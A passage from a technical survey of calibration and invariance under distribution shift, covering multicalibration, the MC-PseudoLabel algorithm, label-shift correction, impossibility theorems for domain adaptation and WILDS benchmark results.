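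The invariance groups are functions whose average is the same for every combination of Φ and Y. They describe shifts in the remaining features that leave the joint distribution of Φ and Y unchanged. A predictor that is multicalibrated on them is invariant across all domains that differ only by such shifts. Every function of the form h(Φ) belongs to the accuracy side. The table shows how the balance changes in the two-bit example.

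| Features kept | Changes that leave the best predictor calibrated | Squared error in the pooled data |
|---|---|---|
| Both bits | None among the invariance groups | 0.109 |
| Stable bit | Any change in how the spurious bit depends on the outcome and the stable bit | 0.1875 |
| None | Any change in how both bits depend on the outcome | 0.25 |

Wu and colleagues prove that keeping more features enlarges the set of functions of Φ and shrinks the set of invariance groups. If the developer keeps every feature, the only invariance groups left are constants, and the result is ordinary multicalibration. The developer therefore controls the trade-off by choosing the grouping functions, while other methods usually control it by weighting a penalty against the loss.

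Without domain labels, the developer needs another way to choose the weights. Wu and colleagues suggest weighting each case by an existing model's squared error, on the assumption that a hidden minority group contains many of the cases the model gets wrong. This makes more sense for numerical outcomes than for yes/no ones. An accurate predictor of a numerical outcome passes the audit if its errors are symmetric around zero. With a yes/no outcome and a correct score of 0.9, the weight is 0.81 for patients without the event and 0.01 for those with it, so the score fails the audit even though it is correct.

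### The MC-PseudoLabel algorithm

To find a predictor that satisfies a feasible collection, Wu and colleagues propose an algorithm called MC-PseudoLabel:

1. Train a model in the usual way and round its scores to a fixed number of levels.
2. Within each level, regress the outcome on the grouping functions. The fitted values may depend on Y as well as X.
3. Use these fitted values as pseudolabels, which replace the original outcomes.
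4. Refit the model to predict the pseudolabels from X alone.
5. Repeat from the rounding step until the gap, meaning the reduction in squared error achieved by the regression in step 2, stops shrinking. Return the predictor from before that regression.

Step 4 is necessary because a new patient's outcome is unknown, so the fitted values cannot themselves serve as predictions.

Another example from Wu and colleagues illustrates the steps with a numerical outcome. Let Y = X₁ + ε₁ and X₂ = Y + ε₂, where X₁, ε₁ and ε₂ are independent normal variables with mean zero and, here, variance 1. X₂ can represent a reading of Y from a hospital's equipment. The grouping function is h = y − x₂, which is positive when the reading is too low. If a hospital's equipment reads low by a small amount δ, the density ratio is approximately 1 + δh.

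The best predictor in the source is (X₁ + X₂)/2, but it fails the audit because the product of h and the predictor's error averages 0.5. The predictor X₁ passes because its error, ε₁, is independent of h, which equals −ε₂.

Starting from the best source predictor, the first regression produces the pseudolabel 0.6X₁ + 0.6Y. The equipment reading is a weaker guide to this mixture than to Y itself, so the refitted model relies on it less. The next rounds continue the process:

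| Round | Weight on X₁ | Weight on X₂ | Squared error in the source | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 1.03 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 1.04 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.007 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The squared error doubles in the source because the algorithm drops a useful feature. At a hospital whose equipment reads 2 units low, the starting predictor's error would be 1.5, while the final predictor's would still be 1.

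If the grouping functions depend only on X, the pseudolabels do too, and a flexible enough model can reproduce them exactly in step 4. The algorithm then reduces to the boosting method of Globus-Harris and colleagues, in which squared error falls every round. If the groups also depend on the outcome, refitting on X can increase the error by more than the regression reduced it, so we can no longer rely on falling error to prove that the algorithm will stop at a good solution.

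### What the algorithm certifies

A small gap implies approximate multicalibration. Suppose the average of h(X, Y) (Y − v) at score v is a. Replacing v with v + ηh changes the average squared error there by −2ηa + η²E[h² | f = v]. The best choice of η lowers the error by a²/E[h² | f = v], as Globus-Harris and colleagues showed for input-based groups. If h² never exceeds B, the gap must therefore be at least the squared multicalibration error divided by B. A gap of at most α/B thus implies that the predictor is α-approximately multicalibrated and, by the equivalence theorem, approximately invariant.

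The required gap can be very small. With two equally large domains, the weights can be as high as 2, so B is 4. Guaranteeing an ECE of at most 0.05 in each domain then requires α = 0.0025 and a gap of about 0.0006. Noise can hide a gap this small because some of the score levels Wu and colleagues use contain only about 30 cases. Regressing on two functions within such a level lowers the squared error by about 2/30 of the outcome's variance, even when there is nothing to correct. If that variance is 0.05, noise contributes about 0.003, roughly five times the required gap.

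The stopping rule also lets the algorithm stop without a certificate. If the grouping functions include h = y, the regression reproduces the outcomes exactly, and refitting leaves the model unchanged. The gap never shrinks, so the algorithm returns its starting predictor.

This happens in the two-bit example too, even though a good solution exists. Each of the pooled predictor's four scores belongs to one combination of bits. Within each combination, knowing whether the spurious bit is right reveals the outcome, so the pseudolabels are the original labels. The algorithm returns the pooled predictor with a gap of 0.109. Wu and colleagues developed the algorithm for numerical outcomes and left classification to future work.

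The convergence proof for invariance groups covers only normally distributed data. It assumes unlimited data, unrounded scores, a model that can represent any function of X, and the best source predictor as the starting point. Under these assumptions, the algorithm converges to the best predictor based on Φ. Each round multiplies the remaining error by roughly M. Φ leaves some of the outcome's variance unexplained, and M is the share of that unexplained variance that the spurious features explain.

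In the equipment example, M is 0.5, so about seven rounds reduce the error to 1% of its initial size. Convergence is slower when the spurious features are more predictive of the outcome given Φ. With M = 0.99, the same reduction takes more than 450 rounds, and if the spurious features determine the outcome exactly given Φ, the algorithm does not converge.

The proof also assumes grouping functions that match Φ, but a developer who knew enough to choose them could fit a model on Φ directly. In practice the groups come from a domain classifier. For ratios estimated this way, Wu and colleagues prove that a small enough gap is a certificate, but they do not prove that the algorithm will reach a gap that small.

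## What must be assumed about the target

All the guarantees so far hold only for targets that meet certain assumptions. These concern how risk depends on the inputs, which cases the source contains, which shifts the developer audited for, and how the target relates to the training domains. With unlabelled cases from the target, a developer can check some of these assumptions but not all.

### The same inputs carry the same risk

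The covariate-shift results assume that the chance of the event given the inputs is the same in source and target. This assumption fails if, for example, a hospital starts using a new drug that halves every patient's risk of relapse, and the drug is not among the inputs. Patients with a score of 0.4 then relapse 20% of the time. Even the source's true probabilities p\* are now twice the true probabilities in the target, and no audit of the source data could have prevented this.

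Multi-domain calibration needs a similar assumption. In their causal model, Wald and colleagues assume that the hospital has no direct effect on the outcome. They point out that if it did, the chance of the outcome given the inputs could be arbitrarily different in a new hospital.

The assumption can also fail when neither biology nor treatment has changed, because the records leave something out. Wu and colleagues describe concept shift as especially common in tabular data, because of missing variables and confounding. If U is an unrecorded group, then

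P(Y = 1 | X = x) = Σ_u P(Y = 1 | X = x, U = u) × P(U = u | X = x).

Even if the first factor is the same everywhere, the left side changes when the group becomes more or less common among patients with identical records. The features must therefore include whatever distinguishes groups with different risks. This is why no auditor could help in the simulation where Ye and Li removed gender and ethnicity.

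An imperfect substitute for the missing variable helps somewhat. In the example of groups A and B, with risks of 0.8 and 0.4, the constant score has an ECE of 0.16 when A's share falls from 50% to 10%. Suppose the records contain a marker that identifies the group correctly 90% of the time in both populations. Calibrated source scores are then 0.76 for patients marked A and 0.44 for those marked B. In the target, only half of the patients marked A belong to A, so their risk is 0.60, while the risk for those marked B is 0.405. The ECE falls to 0.058, but the scores of patients marked A are still 0.16 too high.

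### The source contains every kind of case

*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the source distribution does not determine the chance of an outcome for inputs that never occur in the source. Suppose a clinic where 20% of the patients are children wants to use a model trained at a hospital for adults. The hospital's data are consistent with any risk from 0 to 1 for the children, so the clinic's overall event rate is uncertain by 20 percentage points, however many adults the hospital has treated.

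Assuming covariate shift does not solve this problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) describes a source whose inputs are the odd multiples of a tiny number, all with outcome 0, and a target whose inputs are the even multiples, all with outcome 1. Covariate shift holds because no input occurs in both populations, so no input has two different risks. The two sets of inputs look almost identical on a plot, but a rule that always predicts 0 is right for every source case and wrong for every target case.

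This example violates overlap, the condition that the source contains every kind of case in the target. Giving the source a tiny share of the even multiples would restore overlap, but a sample of realistic size would almost never include them.

Even generous overlap may not be enough when there are many possible inputs. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, prove that the number of cases a learner needs can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives the bound. The source and target samples together must contain at least

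√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) |X|)

cases, where |X| is the number of possible inputs, ε is the allowed error and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The bound applies even if every kind of case is at least half as common in the source as in the target. With 40 yes/no inputs and ε = δ = 0.05, it is about 940,000 cases. In the same setting, a single labelled case from the target would be enough to find the right classifier.

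### The density ratio is near the audit class

If the same inputs carry the same risk in the source and target, and overlap holds, only p\* is calibrated on every possible target. Any other predictor's scores are too low or too high for some part of the source population, and a target could consist of exactly those cases. A developer who uses a simpler predictor must therefore assume that any target will have a density ratio w in or near the audit class. This assumption failed in the earlier example where the audit class had no interaction between age and diabetes.

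A developer who has inputs from the target can partly check this assumption. Let h be a nonnegative audit function that averages 1 over the source and is meant to describe the target. The developer draws source cases with probability proportional to h, mixes them with an equal number of target cases and trains a classifier to tell the two apart. The best possible classifier picks whichever population is more likely at each input, so its accuracy is

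½ E_source[max(w(X), h(X))] = ½ + ¼ E_source | w(X) − h(X) |.

If a classifier reaches 55% accuracy on held-out cases, the average distance between w and h is at least 0.2. Accuracy near 50% is weaker evidence that w and h are close, because another classifier might do better. In the example with age and diabetes, the distance is 0.6 when h = 1. A classifier with an interaction term can be right 65% of the time, while a logistic regression without one can do no better than chance.

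With target inputs, the developer can also estimate the weights w directly and use them to compute the weighted calibration error on source cases, which equals the target's ECE. The developer can then detect miscalibration before any target outcomes are available. This check doesn't depend on the audit class, but it still requires overlap, accurate weights and the same risk for the same inputs in source and target.

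### The target is in the span of the training domains

Under concept shift, a model calibrated in every training domain is guaranteed to be calibrated only on targets that are weighted sums of those domains.

It can be hard to tell that a target is outside the span. In the two-bit example, suppose the spurious bit is wrong 10% of the time at a hospital, as in the first training domain, but the stable bit is wrong 30% of the time instead of 25%. The stable bit's higher error rate makes the stable-bit predictor miscalibrated there.

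The hospital's inputs then don't reveal the problem. Each bit equals 1 in half of the cases, and the two bits agree in 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of them. A mixture with 20% of its cases from the first training domain and 80% from the second has exactly the same input distribution, and the scores would be calibrated on that mixture.

Other departures from the span do change the inputs. If the event's frequency rises to 80% while the stable bit's error rate stays at 25%, the stable bit equals 1 in 65% of cases, compared with 50% in any weighted sum of the training domains. Comparing inputs can therefore refute the assumption but not confirm it.

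### Why label shift breaks calibration

A change in the base rate is one of the most common differences between hospitals. If it comes from label shift, it miscalibrates every predictor calibrated on the source, at every score except 0 and 1.

Under label shift, the density ratio depends only on the outcome. Let it be w₁ for cases with the event and w₀ for cases without it. Take any score v that the predictor gives, and let s be the share of source cases with that score. Because the predictor is calibrated on the source, a share sv of all source cases have score v and the event, and a share s(1 − v) have score v without the event. In the target these shares become w₁sv and w₀s(1 − v), so the event frequency among target cases with score v is

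w₁v / (w₁v + w₀(1 − v)).

The score is calibrated in the target only if this equals v. That holds when v = 0. Otherwise, dividing both sides by v and rearranging gives

(w₁ − w₀)(1 − v) = 0,

so either v = 1 or w₁ = w₀. If the weights are equal, both must be 1, and the base rate has not changed.

For example, if the base rate rises from 50% to 75%, w₁ is 1.5 and w₀ is 0.5, so w₁/w₀ = 3. A score of 0.5 then corresponds to a frequency of 1.5 × 0.5 / (1.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75. Label shift multiplies the odds at every score (the chance of the event divided by the chance of no event) by w₁/w₀, so all the scores between 0 and 1 are wrong in the same direction. In this example, 0.1 should be 0.25, and 0.9 should be 0.96.

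The proof applies to any calibrated predictor, including p\*, predictors that are multicalibrated on every input-based group, and predictors with multi-domain calibration. In the two-bit example, if the base rate rises from 50% to 80%, the stable-bit predictor's score of 0.75 should be 0.92.

A base-rate change caused by covariate shift does no such harm. Suppose the predictor gives 0.8 to group A and 0.4 to group B, and the overall event rate falls from 60% to 44%. The two kinds of shift have different effects:

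| Population | Share in group A | Risk in A | Risk in B | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Target after covariate shift | 10% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 44% |
| Target after label shift | 43% | 0.68 | 0.26 | 44% |

The scores are still right after covariate shift, but after label shift they are too high by 0.12 in A and 0.14 in B.

### Correcting for label shift

If the developer knows the shift is a label shift, the formula above can also correct the scores. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) applies it to binned scores, and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) gives the same adjustment for clinical scores.

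The correction requires the target's base rate, which the developer can estimate from unlabelled cases. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones in the source. Under label shift these rates also hold in the target. If the classifier flags 62.5% of the target's patients, the base rate π satisfies 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.625, so π = 0.75.

In simulations where the base rate rose from 50% to 80%, Podkopaev and Ramdas found that scores corrected with estimated weights were nearly perfectly calibrated, while uncorrected scores were not. The scores must already be close to calibrated in the source, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) points out that classifiers are often overconfident and need calibrating first. Podkopaev and Ramdas prove that the correction multiplies any source calibration error by at most twice the ratio of the larger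 weight to the smaller, with a further error if the weights are estimated. With a ratio of 3, an error of 0.01 could grow to 0.06.

The correction does harm if the shift is a covariate shift. Suppose the developer knows only that 43% of the target's patients belong to A. Under label shift, the risks are 0.68 and 0.26, as in the table. Under covariate shift, they are still 0.80 and 0.40, and the overall rate is 57%. The inputs are the same in both cases, so the developer cannot tell from them which scores to use.

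The direction of cause and effect can help the developer choose between assuming label shift and assuming covariate shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that label shift is a reasonable assumption when the outcome causes the inputs, as diseases cause symptoms. Covariate shift is a more natural assumption when the inputs, such as smoking, cause the outcome.

### No method can do without assumptions

Ben-David and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity can cause any method without labelled target cases to fail. In a version of their example, the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 for inputs between 0.7 and 0.9, and 1 otherwise. The target's inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. The developer wants a threshold rule, which predicts 1 below some point and 0 above it.

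The best threshold for the source is 0.7, which gives the wrong answer only for inputs above 0.9. With this threshold, the rule predicts 0 for every target case. Reweighting the source to match the target leaves only the cases above 0.9, so the developer would choose a rule that predicts 1 for all of them. If every target outcome is 1, the reweighted rule is always right and the unweighted rule is always wrong. If every target outcome is 0, the reverse is true.

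The second possibility breaks covariate shift, since source cases above 0.9 have outcome 1. To show that assuming covariate shift would not help, Ben-David and colleagues let the source and target occupy alternate points between 0.9 and 1, as in the example with odd and even multiples. Both sets of target outcomes are then consistent with covariate shift. A learner receives the same data either way, and each of its predictions is wrong for one of the two targets. Its error rates on the two targets therefore add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more.

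The same argument applies to calibration. If every target outcome is 1, a predictor's ECE is the average of 1 − f(X). If every outcome is 0, its ECE is the average of f(X). The two averages also add up to 1, so no predictor can have an ECE below 0.5 on both targets.

Ben-David and colleagues conclude that two conditions matter more than covariate shift for learning a classifier. The source and target inputs must be similar, as measured by the class of rules under consideration, and some rule in that class must have low error in both populations. Together these conditions are sufficient, and covariate shift cannot replace either.

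### What unlabelled target data can check

Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, separates what a learner can measure without target outcomes from what it must assume. The results concern the error rate of a yes/no classifier h, which may make random choices, and not calibration. Let F be a class of reference classifiers, such as all threshold rules. The shift multiaccuracy error is

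SMAE(h) = max over f in F of ( P_target[h(X) ≠ f(X)] − P_source[Y ≠ f(X)] ).

If SMAE is small, h disagrees with each f in the target at most slightly more often than f is wrong in the source. The learner can estimate the first probability from target inputs alone and the second from source data alone. When the two populations have the same inputs, SMAE becomes MAE(h), a version of multiaccuracy error for classifiers.

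Two more quantities are needed. The discrepancy measures how much the shift in inputs changes the disagreement between h and the reference classifiers:

disc(h) = max over f in F of ( P_target[h(X) ≠ f(X)] − P_source[h(X) ≠ f(X)] ).

The joint error λ is the lowest total error that any one reference classifier has in the two populations:

λ = min over f in F of ( P_source[Y ≠ f(X)] + P_target[Y ≠ f(X)] ).

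Stavropoulos proves two inequalities:

- SMAE(h) ≤ MAE(h) + disc(h). The shift multiaccuracy error is at most the multiaccuracy error in the source plus the discrepancy.
- P_target[Y ≠ h(X)] ≤ SMAE(h) + λ. The target error is at most the shift multiaccuracy error plus the joint error.

To prove the second, let f\* be the classifier with the lowest total error. Whenever h is wrong in the target, either f\* is wrong too or h disagrees with f\*, so the target error of h is at most the target error of f\* plus the rate of disagreement. By the definition of SMAE, that rate is at most the source error of f\* plus SMAE(h). The source and target errors of f\* add up to λ, so the target error of h is at most SMAE(h) + λ.

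The classical bound on the target error is

source error of h + λ + disc(h).

Even if h is the best classifier in F, the first term still equals the lowest source error in F, which Stavropoulos calls opt. Combining the two new inequalities replaces this term with MAE(h), which an algorithm like the boosting method of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues can bring close to zero using only source data. If opt is 0.1 and the source and target are identical, λ is 0.2 and the discrepancy is zero, so the bound falls from 0.3 to 0.2, though ordinary training would give an error close to 0.1.

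In the threshold example, the lowest possible SMAE is 0.35, which a classifier achieves by predicting 1 for a random 45% of the target's cases. It disagrees 55% of the time with the rule that always predicts 1, which has a source error of 0.2, and 45% of the time with the threshold at 0.7, which has a source error of 0.1. In both comparisons, the disagreement rate exceeds the source error by 0.35. If every target outcome is 1, λ is 0.2 and the bound is 0.55. If every outcome is 0, λ is 0.1 and the bound is 0.45. In each case the bound equals the classifier's error rate, but the learner cannot know which case applies without target outcomes.

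### When to refuse

In testable learning with distribution shift, the learner may refuse to give a classifier for the target. Under Stavropoulos's definition, it must refuse if SMAE exceeds a chosen tolerance, and it must accept if the source and target inputs have the same distribution. In the threshold example, it would refuse at any tolerance below 0.35.

One algorithm first trains a multiaccurate classifier on the source. It then multiplies the classifier's predictions by products of the inputs, compares the averages in the source and the target, and rejects the target if any pair differs by too much. For suitable classes and source distributions, passing the test means the discrepancy is small. However, a small tolerance ε can require a long running time. For linear classifiers with d normally distributed inputs, Stavropoulos shows that a broad family of algorithms needs time that grows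 at least as fast as d^(c/ε), where c is a constant.

The learner can accept even when the target error is high, because it cannot observe λ. Suppose the target has the same input distribution as the source, but every outcome is reversed. The learner must accept, and a classifier that was nearly always right in the source is nearly always wrong in the target. The bound still holds, because λ is 1 here. The learner may also refuse unnecessarily, since the definition guarantees acceptance only when the input distribution is unchanged. For example, it might refuse for a hospital with an older population, even though a groupwise predictor would stay calibrated there.

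Refusing individual patients instead of a whole hospital lets the model still score the others. The clinic with 20% children could use the adult model for its adults and refuse to score the children. In PQ learning, which formalizes this approach, the learner may refuse at most a share ε of source cases, and at most a share ε of target cases may be both accepted and misclassified. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that any efficient algorithm that refuses whole populations can be turned into one that refuses single cases, if the same fixed rule determines the outcome in both populations.

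Klivans and colleagues' method divides the inputs into regions. It uses the original algorithm's classifier in regions where that algorithm accepts, and makes no prediction where cases come almost entirely from the target. The remaining regions contain so few target cases that mistakes there hardly matter. They also show that without assumptions about the source inputs, both tasks are as hard as a long-standing open problem in learning theory, even for linear classifiers.

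### Which assumptions a developer can test

In this table, "partly" means that unlabelled target cases can show that the assumption is false but cannot show that it is true.

| Guarantee | Assumption | Testable before deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct averages or calibrated scores under covariate shift | The same inputs carry the same risk | No |
| The same | The features record what distinguishes groups with different risks | No |
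| The same | The source contains every kind of case in the target | Partly |
| The same | The density ratio is in or near the audit class | Partly |
| Calibration within the target's groups under covariate shift | The above, and the audit class also contains the products of the ratio and the groups | Partly for the products |
| Calibration under concept shift, from several training domains | The target's ratio is in the span of the training domains' ratios | Partly |
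| Calibrated scores after a label-shift correction | The inputs given the outcome have the same distribution | Partly |
| Low classification error, from Stavropoulos's bound | SMAE is small | Yes |
| The same | The joint error λ is small | No |

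## Tests on held-out domains

The theorems on invariance cover only linear predictors or a small number of possible inputs, so only experiments can show whether calibrating a neural network in several domains helps it in a new domain. Wald and colleagues tested this in 2021 with three methods. The first chooses between trained models, the second rescales a model's scores, and the third retrains part of the model.

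### Choosing, rescaling or retraining

To choose a model, the developer first recalibrates each candidate and measures its ECE on held-out cases from every training domain. They then discard models with accuracy below a chosen threshold and pick the one with the lowest average ECE among the rest. The threshold excludes the useless constant predictor. Recalibration comes first because an invariant model may need only a relabelling of its scores.

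The second method uses isotonic regression, which replaces each score with a new one and never reverses the order of two cases. The ordinary version fits this function, z, to the pooled data. The robust version picks the z that minimises the squared error in the worst training domain:

max over e of (1/N_e) Σ (z(f(x_i)) − y_i)²,

where the sum runs over the N_e held-out cases from domain e.

The domain with the largest squared error isn't always the one with the worst calibration. Suppose every patient has a score of 0.9 at the two hospitals where 85% and 95% of patients with that score are ill. Ordinary isotonic regression leaves the score at 0.9, which is wrong by 0.05 at each hospital. The robust version lowers it to 0.85, the best score for the first hospital, because that hospital has the larger squared error even at that score (0.1275, against 0.0575 at the second). This doubles the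 worst calibration error, to 0.10 at the second hospital.

The third method adds a penalty called CLOvE (Calibration Loss Over Environments) to the training loss. Let p_i be the model's confidence in its prediction for case i, which is the larger of f(x_i) and 1 − f(x_i), and let c_i be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty is

CLOvE = Σ_e (1/m_e²) Σ_{i,j} (c_i − p_i)(c_j − p_j) k(p_i, p_j),

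where i and j run over all m_e cases from domain e. The kernel k is a function that is large when two confidences are close and small when they are far apart.

Suppose a model is 90% confident about every scan from one hospital but right about only 80% of them. The confidences are all equal, so k is the same for every pair, and if k is 1, the double sum is the square of the average of c − p, which is (0.8 − 0.9)² = 0.01. If the model were right about 90% of the scans, the penalty would be zero. In IRMv1's penalty, errors at one confidence level can cancel errors at another, but the kernel prevents this when the levels are far apart. With a suitable kernel and unlimited data, the penalty is zero only if the confidences are calibrated in every domain.

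For yes/no outcomes, this is slightly weaker than requiring calibrated scores. Suppose half the cases score 0.9 and the event happens in all of them. The other half score 0.1, and the event happens in 20% of them. The model is 90% confident in every case and correct in 90% of them, so the penalty is zero even though every score is off by 0.1.

### Accuracy on the WILDS benchmarks

Wald and colleagues used four datasets from WILDS, a collection built around shifts that occur in practice:

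- FMoW: satellite images to sort into 62 types of building and land use. The training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the test images from 2016 to 2018.
- Camelyon17: tissue images that may contain a tumour. Four Dutch hospitals supplied the training data and a fifth supplied the test data.
- CivilComments: online comments that may be toxic. The domains are eight demographic identities that a comment may mention.
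- PovertyMap: satellite images for estimating household wealth. The training data cover 13 African countries and the test data cover five others.

The table shows averages over four training runs of each model. It covers models that began with empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary training method that minimises average loss on the pooled data.

| Dataset and measure | ERM | Ordinary isotonic | Robust isotonic | CLOvE |
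|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW, accuracy in the worst region (%) | 32.63 | 33.09 | 37.19 | 44.16 |
| Camelyon17, accuracy (%) | 66.66 | 71.23 | 71.22 | 75.75 |
| CivilComments, average accuracy over groups (%) | 63.65 | 76.98 | 78.99 | 80.39 |
| PovertyMap, correlation with true wealth | 0.832 | 0.827 | 0.834 | – |

PovertyMap has no CLOvE result because the penalty requires predictions that are either right or wrong, and models for this dataset predict wealth as a number. Isotonic regression barely changed the correlation on PovertyMap.

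The clearest gain is on FMoW, at 11.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.2 if the runs are independent. Ordinary isotonic regression accounts for almost none of it. On CivilComments, however, ordinary isotonic regression on pooled data, which needs no domain labels, produced about 80% of the gain. Isotonic regression cannot change the order of the scores, so it must have raised accuracy by changing which comments fall above the cutoff for "toxic".

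On Camelyon17, the robust version did no better than the ordinary one. CLOvE's gain of 9.1 points is uncertain because the ERM models' accuracy had a standard deviation of 14.4 points. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 7.6 points.

Of the three classification tasks, only Camelyon17 had an entirely new domain in its test set. FMoW's test images come from later years than its training images but from the same five world regions. The identities in the CivilComments test set all appear in training, so that test set is closer to a new mixture of known groups than to a new domain.

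Some of CLOvE's gain may also come from extra training rather than from its penalty. Wald and colleagues trained the original models on the training set, then used the validation set to train a new three-layer network, with the penalty, on top of each model's internal features. On Camelyon17, this meant 60,000 more labelled images. The main tables include no version of this second stage without the penalty.

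The main tables also report accuracy rather than calibration, and a classifier can become more accurate in a new domain while remaining badly calibrated. However, Wald and colleagues show that, on Camelyon17, models with lower average ECE at the training hospitals tended to be more accurate at the fifth hospital.

The baseline has since improved. In 2026 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a network pretrained on ImageNet reached 86.83% accuracy on Camelyon17 with ordinary training. The best result in the 2021 tables was 79.96%, from CLOvE combined with DeepCORAL, a training method that makes the means and covariances of features similar across domains.

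### Choosing a model by its calibration error

Wald and colleagues tested their selection rule on Colored MNIST, where colour is the spurious feature. They trained 300 models, 100 each with ERM, IRMv1 and CLOvE, and varied the training settings. Average ECE in the training domains correlated with accuracy in the target domain at −0.92, compared with −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty.

They then pooled the models trained with the original error rates, under which colour usually points to the wrong label in the target. The model with the best validation accuracy was right 85% of the time in training but only 11% in the target. Among the models that met an accuracy threshold just below 75%, the one with the lowest ECE was right 65% of the time in the target.

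This dataset suits the rule unusually well. Its one spurious feature is colour, and any model that relies on colour is both miscalibrated in training and wrong in the target, so a strong correlation is expected. Accuracy in the target also depended on the accuracy threshold, and fell sharply when the threshold was above 75%, the accuracy of the best colour-blind predictor. A developer with real data wouldn't know that limit.

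Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, tried a similar rule on harder data and measured calibration in the unseen domain. They used five training methods on three image benchmarks, with three training domains and one held-out domain per run, for 540 runs. They saved 51 versions of the network in each run. Their rule keeps the versions whose validation accuracy is within half a percentage point of the best, then picks the one with the best combination of log loss and calibration error in the training domains.

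The rule was developed on one benchmark and evaluated on the 360 runs from the other two. Calibration error in the held-out domain fell from 2.77 to 2.48 on Office-Home, which has images of everyday objects in four styles, and from 9.10 to 8.90 on TerraIncognita, which has photographs from wildlife cameras. These figures are based on squared gaps, so they are not comparable with ordinary ECE. Accuracy rose by 0.2 percentage points on average, which could be chance. In 14% of all 540 runs, the rule lowered accuracy by at least one percentage point.

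Calibration itself may explain little of even this small gain. Across all the runs, Liu and colleagues could not distinguish their rule's results from those of a rule that ranked the same versions by log loss alone. They also found that, without the accuracy requirement, choosing the version with the lowest ECE on Office-Home selected the network from before training began in 94% of runs, and the average accuracy was 2.6%.

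With only one training domain, calibration error seems no more useful than ordinary accuracy for choosing a model. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) trained many classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested them on distorted versions of the images. They aimed to select the model with the smallest drop from its training accuracy, and scored each selection rule from 0 (it chose the best available model) to 1 (the worst). ECE on the training data scored 0.21, validation accuracy on clean images 0.18 and random choice 0.39.

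### Tuning without target data

CLOvE's results depend on λ, the weight of the penalty relative to the ordinary loss. Developers normally tune such a setting on validation data from the training domains. Spurious features improve predictions in those domains, so tuning this way tends to select a small λ, which lets the model keep using them. The best λ depends on how much the spurious relationships change in the target domain, and developers may not be able to tell that from the training domains.

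Wu and colleagues measured how much this matters by comparing CLOvE with their own algorithm, MC-PseudoLabel, which audits joint grouping functions and has no such weight. They tried 20 combinations of settings for each method and chose among them with three rules: the best average result on the training domains, the best result in the worst training domain, and the best result on data from outside the training domains. A developer with no target data can use only the first two.

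One dataset is ACSIncome, where the task is to predict income from US census records and each occupation is a domain. The other is PovertyMap, where Wu and colleagues computed the correlation between predicted and true wealth separately for urban and rural areas and reported the lower value. "Without target data" in the table refers to the first rule. GroupDRO minimises the loss in the worst training domain.

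| Method | ACSIncome error, without target data | ACSIncome error, tuned on the target | PovertyMap correlation, without target data | PovertyMap correlation, tuned on other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.487 | 0.452 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| GroupDRO | 0.481 | 0.433 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| CLOvE | 0.455 | 0.450 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MC-PseudoLabel | 0.428 | 0.411 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| ERM trained on the target | – | 0.332 | – | 0.71 |

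On ACSIncome, tuning on target data lowered ERM's error by 0.035, slightly more than the 0.032 gained by switching from ERM to CLOvE without target data. GroupDRO was hardly better than ERM when tuned without target data, but second only to MC-PseudoLabel when tuned with it. A study that tunes on target data can therefore credit a method with an improvement that a developer could not obtain in practice.

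CLOvE has the same problem on PovertyMap. It tied for the best result, 0.51, when tuned on data from outside the training countries, but scored 0.46, below ERM, when tuned on data from the training countries. Under the worst-domain rule, it scored 0.42.

On ACSIncome, MC-PseudoLabel closed 38% of the gap between ERM and a model trained on the target domain, compared with 21% for CLOvE. On PovertyMap, MC-PseudoLabel beat ERM by only 0.02, with standard errors of about 0.07. PovertyMap's domain labels distinguished urban from rural areas, but the test data came from new countries, so the training domains may have contained little information about the shift between countries.

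The task in a third dataset, VesselPower, was to predict a merchant ship's power consumption, and the training and test data differed in time and wind speed. The dataset had no domain labels, so Wu and colleagues weighted cases by an existing model's squared error. Without target data, MC-PseudoLabel had an error of 1.61, compared with 1.92 for ERM and 1.69 for the two best alternatives. Across settings, its error on the training distribution also predicted its error in the target, which was not true of ERM. If this holds more widely, a developer could tune the algorithm on source data alone.

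These results do not directly replicate the 2021 experiments. All three tasks predict a number, so Wu and colleagues must have adapted CLOvE, which originally applied only to classification. They also measured prediction error and correlation rather than the calibration of the scores in the target domain.

### Calibration error in unseen domains

The studies that do measure calibration find that it often gets much worse. Dong and colleagues calibrated a classifier on images of handwritten digits and house numbers, then tested it on a third set of digit images. Its ECE was 1.5% on the first two sets and 16.2% on the third. *RoboJev* (2026) describes a model that watches a robot and estimates the probability that it completed its task. The model's ECE rose from 3.2% on a familiar type of robot arm to 14.8% in unseen domains, where its estimates were often too low. Miscalibrated image classifiers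 are usually overconfident, but correcting for overconfidence would make these estimates worse.

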